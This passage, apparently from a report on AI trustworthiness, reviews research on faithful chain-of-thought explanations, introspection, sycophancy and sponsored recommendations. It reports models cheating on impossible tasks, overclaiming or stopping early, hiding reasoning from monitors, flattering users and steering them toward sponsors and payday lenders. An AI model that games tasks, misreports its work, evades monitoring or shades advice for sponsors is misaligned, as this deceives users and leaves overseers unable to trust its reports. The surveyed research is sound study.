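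A company may also not notice how much it is losing. Wen and colleagues point out that the people who judge a developer's models are open to the same convincing mistakes as anyone else. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less trustworthy than Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual use of the models and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own tests and its staff's experience, and he thinks commercial motives or other biases may explain the rest. He also cites Anthropic's figures showing that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated about 20% of the time on tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, despite clear instructions not to. Earlier models cheated at a similar rate, and he guesses that Anthropic had been trying to lower it.

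Neither forecast comes due until April 2027, and no published test has repeated his tasks. K-Bench is the closest available measure of progress, although it had no earlier round to compare with and tested single requests instead of long unsupervised projects. Its figures for Claude Opus 5, a successor to the models he used, are consistent with his guess about which fault would be harder to fix. The judges tagged 3.6% of its assessments for stopping early and declaring the task done, and 32.6% for overclaiming.

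Greenblatt thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. Developers need such work too, for instance when they decide which lines of research to pursue. He notes that models often declare a difficult result impossible when the obstacle is far from clear. Like the fund's analyst who decides not to buy, a developer that accepts such a report and drops the project never learns what would have happened otherwise.

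## An AI's account of its own reasoning and nature

When an AI recommends buying a freight company's shares and writes in its investment memo, "I weighed cost most heavily", nobody can confirm that statement from a log. The recommendation came from billions of small calculations, none of which has a label such as "cost".

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, which is separate from whether it is accurate. Suppose the system recommends buying because the analyst's question sounded hopeful, then justifies the recommendation with three paragraphs about cash flow. The explanation is unfaithful even if the recommendation is right and every sentence about cash flow is true.

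### Three kinds of self-report

Models make statements about why they gave an answer, about how sure they are and what they know, and about what they are or want. These three kinds of statement differ in what evidence could contradict them and who holds that evidence.

| Self-report | Example | What could contradict it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why I answered as I did | "I weighed cost most heavily" | Many repeat runs with one input changed; measurements inside the model | Anyone who pays for the runs; only the holder of the model's weights for measurements inside it |
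| How sure I am, what I know | "I'm certain of the revenue figure" | A record of how often such statements proved right | Whoever keeps the record, usually the developer |
| What I am or want | "I have no stake in which shares you buy" | Training records, instructions and sponsor contracts; a pattern across many decisions | Mostly the developer |

Weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish theirs, which lets outsiders study what happens inside these "open-weight" models. Companies that sell access to a closed model keep the weights private, so customers cannot study what happens inside it.

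Some of a model's statements about what it is are easy to confirm but show little self-knowledge. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a "transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting anything. Statements about aims are testable when someone knows the right answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite an experiment in which models trained to make risky choices could describe that tendency when asked. The researchers could check the descriptions because they had trained the tendency into the models.

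Nobody has a set of correct answers against which to check an AI's reports of its feelings. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, altered the internal state of the company's Claude Opus 4.1 model, and in some runs the model described an emotional response to the change. He could confirm the change from his records, but the experiment could not show whether anything inside the model corresponded to the emotion it described.

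### The planted-hint test

Researchers get round the lack of a record by supplying a cause themselves. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. If the answer changes to B, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Read the reasoning the model wrote on the way to B, and see whether it mentions the hint.

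The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose explanation mentions the hint. If a tester asks 500 questions, the hint changes 100 answers, and 30 of those 100 explanations mention it, the rate is 30%. The other 400 questions do not count because the hint had no visible effect on them. A few of the 100 answers might have changed even without the hint. If ten would have, and none of their explanations mentioned the hint, the real rate would be 30 out of 90, or 33%.

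*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method of testing models' explanations to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading hints to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert. The hints changed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, 39%.

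Anthropic also studied how training affects faithfulness, which bears directly on premise 4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results raised faithfulness a little, then stopped helping. When models learned to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is unsurprising if the reward depends only on the answer, because mentioning the hint then adds no reward.

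Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not do reliably better. For DeepSeek-R1 the rate was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. This doesn't show that the model improved, because Young's hints were more explicit, the hosted version may have changed, and the two studies counted mentions slightly differently.

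These rates come from the chain of thought, which customers may never read. By a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 changed answers from 12 open-weight models. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. Customers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases from the answer alone, and in about 88% if they also read the reasoning.

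### What counts as a mention

Suppose a model answers C to a question, but is then given the same question with a hint that a professor suggests B. It writes "The professor suggests B, but let me work it out myself", does some algebra and arrives at B. A keyword search would classify this explanation as faithful because it mentions the hint. But the explanation also presents B as the result of independent work, which is probably untrue.

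Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers and got different faithfulness rates. A keyword search gave 74.4%. When three language models reviewed the cases the search had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in each case relied on the hint, which gave a rate of 69.7%.

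| Hint | Keywords plus three reviewers | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A hidden label gives the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's hint, the lenient method accepted 883 explanations that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that the lenient method rejected. The choice of method also changes the rankings: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 models under the lenient method and seventh under the strict one. A buyer who wanted the most faithful model would therefore have to decide which ranking to use.

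The strict method is closer to what a customer needs, because she wants to know what the answer depended on. But Young compared the automatic methods only with one another, not with human judgments, so nobody knows how often Sonnet was wrong.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make the more basic objection that leaving out the hint does not make an explanation unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced an answer, so the explanation may be true but incomplete. With three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. They then tested those explanations in two other ways, by replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed, and by making the model unlearn individual reasoning steps. For some models, more than half of the "unfaithful" explanations passed one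 of these tests, which means the written reasoning did affect the answer.

The researchers also asked each model for many explanations of the same answer. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Google's gemma-3-4b-it and below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was a hidden label or a pattern of marks, sampling more explanations barely raised the chance for any of the three. If each of gemma's explanations were equally likely to mention the professor, a likelihood of about 13% would be enough to produce that 90%. Researchers can fairly call this incompleteness, but a customer who reads one explanation would still miss the decisive influence about seven times in eight.

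### Spotting an unfaithful explanation without a hint

In ordinary use nobody plants a hint, so the customer has to judge an explanation from its text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tested how well that works on five sets of explanations already labelled faithful or unfaithful. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which weights both labels equally, so guessing scores 50%. A language model that read only the visible reasoning of a Qwen3 model averaged 57.5%, little better than chance. The best detector, a classifier that used the model's weights to track its internal calculations, reached 74.9%, so it was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

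Checking a model's answers tells customers little about whether its explanations are faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured faithfulness without hints, by testing whether each step in a chain of thought depends only on the earlier steps that logically support it. On mathematics and on questions that need several facts, unfaithful reasoning had only a weak or inconsistent link to wrong answers. It was more consistently linked to the model's own uncertainty, which customers don't see. A company could therefore fix every wrong answer its customers complain about without making its models' explanations more faithful.

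### Can a model observe its own workings?

If a model could observe its own calculations, its explanations would deserve more trust than an outsider's guess. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model, with the right prompting, can report things about its own computation that nobody could reliably work out from its behaviour.

Any test of a model's self-knowledge has to rule out guessing. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives a simple case involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature was high or low, but a different model that reads the same sentence does just as well, because erratic wording reveals a high temperature to any reader.

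*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings as mixed. A model trained to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

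Lindsey tested whether a model can report on its internal state by changing that state himself. He recorded a model's activity as it processed a word such as "bread", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity during a later conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time.

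Lindsey included checks against guessing. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more likely to agree. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the injected word, since otherwise it could have read the word in its own text. Lindsey describes the model's ability to detect injections as highly unreliable.

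Later experiments limit what can be concluded from the 20% result. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the test with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on their location in the network, and gave no false alarms in 30 trials without one. But it rarely named the concept correctly, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". It seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed a common word. Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions whose answer was plainly no. At one setting, injections led Qwen to report feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time. It detected injections more often than that at the same setting, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

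Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect injected concepts as injections at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my internal state" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials, so the results can't show which one a model detected. They added trials in which the prompt, not an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, although the instructions explained the difference. This suggests that the models were responding to unusual states in general.

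*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no ability in eight smaller open-weight models to report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered parts of each model's computation in some runs and nothing in others, then asked the model whether anything had changed. Over more than 78,000 measurements, the models' reports were no better than guessing. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier that read the internal activity detected the alterations with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. Ferrara planned a control for each model using random disturbances of equal impact, but got it fully working for only one. This does little to weaken the finding, because the control is meant to rule out false successes.

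Model size may explain part of the disagreement, since Ferrara's largest model had 15 billion parameters (internal numbers) and Lederman and Mahowald's had hundreds of billions. The location of the alteration also matters. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside a 32-billion-parameter model and asked the model which one they had changed. It was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the first layer, but 37.7% when they made it a few layers later. A simple classifier could locate the change better than chance even in an untrained network. Finding such a change is therefore easy, and success at it is poor evidence that a model can report on the rest of its reasoning.

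Singh and colleagues describe the closest experiment to the memo's claim "I weighed cost most heavily." Researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when sorting examples, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This is encouraging because the experimenters knew the true weights and the inputs did not reveal them. But the models may have been recalling a fact about themselves stored during training, not observing the decision as they made it. A model would have no such fact to recall if an analyst's hopeful tone tilted one recommendation.

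Training can also give a model the ability to report on its internal events. Ferrara tested a model trained to detect the kind of alteration he used, and it classified all 200 trials correctly, including the 100 with no alteration. So a developer that can produce an internal event on purpose and grade the model's answers could train the model to report that event truthfully.

### Who would pay for a faithful explanation?

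The analyst may want an explanation to persuade the fund's investment committee, and one that reads well is enough for that. She may also want it to check the argument, and an unfaithful explanation serves that purpose too. If the cash-flow reasoning holds up, it is a reason to buy the shares whatever led the system to recommend them, just as a proof is valid however the mathematician found it.

A customer who wants to predict what an AI system will do next needs its explanations to reflect its actual reasoning. If it made a recommendation because she sounded hopeful, she should discount every future memo that agrees with her. She has no good way to find this out. Suppose a proper test needs 200 reruns at $5 each, and the answer would save her $300 on this memo. She will skip the $1,000 test, so a developer whose model explains itself more faithfully cannot charge her more than a rival whose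 explanations are merely fluent.

Customers who make the same decision many times can spread the $1,000 over all of them. For a bank that screens 50,000 loan applications a year, that comes to two cents each. The bank could change only an applicant's address and see whether the result changed. Such tests put real pressure on the developer, but mostly to remove the influence of the address, because a bank that can measure what drives the decisions has little need for the model's own account of them.

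The lack of customer demand for faithfulness matters more because developers may be able to improve faithfulness without sacrificing accuracy. Liu and colleagues developed training methods that improved their measure of faithfulness without making answers less accurate, so k in the model of two competing tasks need not be positive here. Customers still give the developer no reason to use such methods, or to test whether the improvement holds on questions unlike those in training.

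Developers have their own safety reason to want models to report their reasoning faithfully. If a model writes out its plans before acting, a person or a second model can read them and catch an attempt to cheat or cause harm. Young cites an argument that this monitoring can work even if the reasoning is not fully faithful, as long as signs of misconduct tend to show up in it. He also cites evidence that models can hide reasoning in text that looks ordinary to people. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

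The safety motive overlaps only partly with what customers need. A developer watching for misconduct cares most about cases like the stolen answer and the exploited grader. By Sonnet's strict count, the models' reasoning disclosed those hints 79.4% and 77.7% of the time. It disclosed the influences that resemble flattery or stubbornness much less often, at 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A developer also reads the chain of thought, while the customer may see only the answer. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought, by the keyword count, and in none of its final answers.

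## Flattery, sponsorship and other shaded judgments

Advice can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a traveller asks an AI system for a quiet hotel near the station for under $150. It answers that the Grand has a rooftop terrace, a lively bar and a generous breakfast, and that the Linden is simpler and some guests find its rooms small. All of that is true, but the answer leaves out that the Linden costs $95 and the Grand $145, that the Linden is three minutes from the station and the Grand fifteen, and that only the Grand's guests complain about noise.

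Advice is shaded if it meets three conditions:

1. None of its sentences is plainly false.
2. Something other than the user's needs, such as a sponsor's payment or a training reward for pleasing people, changed what it selects, emphasises or ranks.
3. The change leaves the user with a wrong impression about something that matters to the decision.

The hotel answer meets conditions 1 and 3, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it meets condition 2. A system with no sponsor might write the same words because the Grand has more reviews online. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparing what a system does with and without the commercial arrangement. In simplified form, the influence is

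$$P(x \mid \text{sponsored}) - P(x \mid \text{not sponsored})$$

where x is a recommendation of the Grand and the request is the same in both cases. If the system recommends the Grand in 70 of 100 runs with a sponsorship deal and in 40 of 100 without one, the influence is 30 percentage points. The traveller sees one answer and has no way to switch the deal off.

Suppose a founder asks for feedback on a plan to sell meal kits for $20 each when they cost $23 to make and deliver. The system praises the brand and the size of the market, and adds that she may want to revisit her costs as the company grows. This reply is shaded because it will probably leave her thinking that her costs are a minor issue. A gentle reply could still have given her the right picture if it had praised the brand and then told her that she would lose $3 on every kit.

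There is no sponsor to remove here, so a test of condition 2 has to change what the user says about the work. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, using arguments, mathematical work and poems. Excluding ties, the feedback became more positive in 79.5% of comparisons when the user added "I wrote" this, 94.7% for "I really like" this, and 2.2% for "I really dislike" this. If the remarks made no difference, each figure would be about 50%.

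A model that overpraises everyone's work equally would pass this test, but the founder can catch it by submitting a plan she knows to be bad. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT from the second half of 2025 in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One user had given ChatGPT weak startup ideas, found that it supported all of them, and called it a "yes man". This check takes a few minutes, but it only shows that the praise is unreliable. The founder still has to find out what is wrong with her real plan.

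### Two experiments on flattery

Do customers punish flattery? Two experiments seem to give opposite answers.

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They guessed first and gave a final answer later. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose to on the other two. Half had the standard ChatGPT, and half had a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people (94%) used the chatbot and followed it throughout, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) with the flattering version.

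Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants. About half read a scenario and an AI reply to it, and the rest discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. In both groups, people rated the flattering AI's replies about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering AI also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the less agreeable one.

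People can check a date but not who was right in a quarrel, which may explain the difference in results, though the experiments also differ in several other ways.

| | Carro | Cheng and colleagues, live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Facts with one right answer | A conflict from the participant's own life |
| Strength of the flattery | Highly exaggerated | Similar to that of leading commercial models |
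| Alternative | Standard ChatGPT | The same model, told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" |
| Measure | Whether people kept using the AI and followed it | Ratings and stated intentions |

The choice of comparison matters most in the second experiment, where people preferred an AI that took their side to one instructed to condemn them. This is weaker evidence than a preference for flattery over balanced advice would be. The study with written scenarios made a fairer comparison. Its less agreeable reply followed the verdict of Reddit users who had judged the case, and people still rated the flattering reply 9% higher.

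Carro's experiment directly tested the effect of checkability by showing half of each group the right answer after each question. Of the people given the flattering chatbot, 29 relied on it throughout, including 16 who never saw the answers and, by subtraction, 13 who did. If each half had 25 people, those are 64% and 52%, and chance could easily produce a gap of three people. Stated trust fell significantly among those who saw the answers and did not change significantly among those who didn't. This is only weak evidence that checking matters, because a significant change in one small group but not in another doesn't establish a difference between them.

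People could also spot the flattery without having the correct answers. Of the 16 who kept relying on the chatbot, 15 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. They may have kept using it because they were paid a fixed sum and wanted to finish. Others may have stopped because a chatbot that repeats your guess is no help, even if you trust it. Carro also excluded 70 people, 41% of participants, because they did not follow the instructions or because the chatbot meant to flatter them gave accurate answers instead.

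Carro shows that people turn away from flattery they can see. Someone who asks a chatbot when something happened expects it to correct a wrong guess now and then, and notices when it never does, but someone who asks about a quarrel may not expect to be contradicted. Cheng and colleagues' participants called the AI "objective" or "fair" about as often when it flattered them as when it did not. Neither experiment shows whether people would notice moderate flattery about facts or exaggerated flattery about quarrels.

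### An accurate assistant that people liked less

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was mildly flattering, one was strongly flattering, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. All four scored between 53.0% and 54.3% on general knowledge questions. But after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, the mildly flattering one 44.7% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%.

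Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. A developer choosing between these two by their ratings would pick the ordinary version, which gives in more easily.

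The raters had not seen the factual errors, because the accuracy tests used different questions, so the study doesn't show that anyone prefers wrong answers. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they did not separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement. If so, a developer could train a model to disagree more politely without lowering its ratings. The objective version also left people less sure of their opinions in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. That may benefit people on contested questions, though they don't enjoy it.

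Neither flattering version got better ratings than the ordinary model, so on this evidence a developer has little to gain by making its model flatter more than it already does. But the ordinary model was already far from neutral, agreeing with the user's stated view between 71.7% and 79.9% of the time on three sets of opinion questions with two possible answers.

In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The final emails, graded by an AI, did not differ significantly in quality between versions. The emails were simple, and a harder task might have shown a difference. But if flattering feedback doesn't visibly harm the work, the writer has no reason to complain.

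### Sponsored books

Flattery often comes from training on people's reactions, while a sponsor's influence can come from a single instruction. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and the others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

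Afterwards, people said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scores zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
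| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference by itself, so nearly all of the gap between 22.4% and 61.2% comes from the instruction to persuade. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on disclosure alone.

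Concealing the promotion lost the sponsor some sales but made the promotion very hard to notice. Only 14.6% of people in that group reported any bias, slightly more than the roughly 12% that the published scores imply for the search group.

The models mostly shaded their descriptions of the books. They made outright false claims about sponsored books only 3 percentage points more often than about the others. But they used superlatives or emotional language about sponsored books 96 points more often, and added warnings or caveats to the other books 55 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also about 67 words longer. Salvi and colleagues found that warnings about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them were most strongly linked to readers choosing a sponsored book. The models chose their own techniques, so this link may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.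 The hotel answer both warns about the Linden and describes it flatly.

The readers seem to have lost little. Because sponsorship was assigned at random, a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. When offered a dollar instead of the book, people who had been steered kept the book about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the people in each persuasion group changed their minds and gave up the book. The study tested one cheap product in one session, and people may be harder to steer when they are spending a month's pay.

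### Sponsored flights and the comparison table

Bias toward a sponsor matters more when the sponsored product is plainly worse for the user. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told models that they were booking assistants for a site with sponsorship deals, then had a user ask for a flight. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other one. According to a summary by Goodie, a marketing firm, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Differences that large suggest that developers can reduce this bias, although a user of one model doesn't see how the others would have answered.

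Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. These figures depend on which AI system classified the replies. For the same replies from the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 47% to 71%.

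Users could also defend themselves by asking for a neutral table of all the flights and then for the cheapest acceptable one. This lowered the open-weight models' rate to 1.0% and the OpenAI models' to zero, and the result barely varied by classifier. It worked better than instructing the system to serve only the customer, which lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

The table may not explain all of the improvement, because the request also told the model how to choose. Simply asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule cut the open-weight models' rate to 2.4%. A traveller who wants the cheapest flight hardly needs advice, and the model already had both flights' prices. The hotel question is harder because "quiet" has no agreed measure, and the system that favours the Grand would also decide which hotels to list and what to enter for noise. A table would still have helped,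 since it would probably have shown the prices and walking times.

The defence also works only if the user suspects something. In another of the tests, the user had already named the airline to book. GPT-4o still brought up the sponsored alternative in 79 of 100 trials, and in 71% of those it didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

Maier and colleagues do not think that tables help people in financial distress. When they told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, both OpenAI models promoted one to a struggling user in all 200 trials. The open-weight models did so in 95.8% of trials. They counted promotions by searching replies for lenders' names and terms such as "payday loan". This would also have counted warnings against the loans, but a hand check of 30 replies suggested that such cases were rare. A borrower might discover the loan's cost within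 weeks but still not know that someone had paid for the recommendation.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal shaded judgments. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include advertisements in its answers lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

### What the main assistants promise about advertising

In these experiments, researchers told the models to favour sponsors. Most companies that sell AI assistants say they don't do this. Qiu and Mei compiled the official policies as of May 2026, and the table adds a later change to ChatGPT's policy.

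| Assistant | Commercial features | Stated policy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans; a test of ads beside generated images from October | Ads do not influence answers |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation | Ads are separate from the answer |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads above, below and, in some countries, inside the overview | Google's existing auctions choose the ads |
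| Meta AI | Help with shopping | Conversations may be used to personalise ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms; no paid placement in answers is disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings with direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude (Anthropic) | None | No ads, no influence by advertisers on answers, no unrequested product placements |

ChatGPT's policy has changed the most. Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and had begun to accept some ads for health and financial products. By late October, ChatGPT had attracted over 100,000 advertisers in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements* (2026) reports that from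 30 October OpenAI may rewrite an ad's text to fit the user's conversation unless the advertiser opts out. The ads remain labelled, and OpenAI maintains that they do not influence answers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

A user can see whether an ad has a label and sits below the answer. Outsiders can also study labelled ads in bulk. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), for example, examines who sees them. But no user can confirm from a single answer that the ads didn't influence it. Qiu and Mei similarly argue that the industry's policies deal with visible product mentions, while changes of emphasis or omissions are harder to detect and contest.

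The promise of independence is still worth something, because a leaked contract or internal document could contradict it. OpenAI has recently weakened one such promise. Its documentation for shopping results used to state that ChatGPT selected products independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. In November 2026, AdExchanger's *OpenAI's New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* reported that the new version only states that the results "are not ads" and refers readers to a description of how products are selected. In what AdExchanger calls the cynical view, OpenAI is making room for partners to influence recommendations. The deletion does not show that any partner has done so, but if one did, customers could no longer accuse OpenAI of breaking this promise.

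### Why the GPT-4o update was caught

The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 is the best evidence that customers can punish shaded judgment. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and supporting delusions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and thanked the people who had spoken up.

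Ordinary measures of customer satisfaction had not detected the problem. Some expert testers at OpenAI had reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but the company gave more weight to early users' approval. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. The pressure that worked came from people who posted examples and from the press. Willison (2025) noted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists had already contacted him about the story. There is no published evidence that customers left.

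Several things made this case unusually visible. The flattery was so extreme that anyone could submit an absurd idea and prove the fault with a single screenshot of the praise. It also began suddenly, so people could compare the model with the one they had used a few days earlier. And ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could recognise one another's examples as the same fault because they all got the same default personality.

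A small tilt is harder to detect. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that recommend a sponsor's hotel from 50% to 55%. No single screenshot would reveal the change, because the old version often recommended the same hotel. A tester would need about 1,560 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the share rose by half a point a month, there would be no sudden change for people to notice.

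Users' memories are a poor substitute for such a comparison. One Reddit user in Noshin and colleagues' study recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and complained that versions after May agreed with everything. But the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery came out in April, although the user may have been thinking of an earlier version.

The withdrawal also left ordinary flattery in place. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o older than the withdrawn update, on 2,000 posts whose writers Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers cleared the writer of fault in 51% of cases. Reddit users can be wrong, but neutral answers would be unlikely to differ from their verdicts that often in the writer's favour. Customers had been using models like these for months without a comparable outcry.

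## Forecasts and stated confidence, checked late and in bulk

The memo's 70% forecast includes a number, unlike its recommendation to buy. One result cannot refute that number, which is partly why the law protects companies whose forecasts fail. But anyone who records many forecasts can eventually compare the stated probabilities with how often the predicted events happened.

### A score that rewards honest numbers

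The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the company's profit margin rises and 0.49 if not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind an ongoing test of AI forecasters, treats 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast.

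Suppose an adviser believes that an event has a chance q of happening but reports r. With probability q the event happens and the report costs (1 − r)². Otherwise it costs r². The adviser therefore expects to lose

$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The adviser's report cannot change q(1 − q), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (r − q)², is zero when the report r matches the belief q and positive otherwise. An adviser who believes an event is 60% likely and reports 60% expects to lose 0.24. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected loss to 0.33. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call a scoring rule "proper" if the true probability is the best report. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing and gives a forecaster no reason to state a probability.

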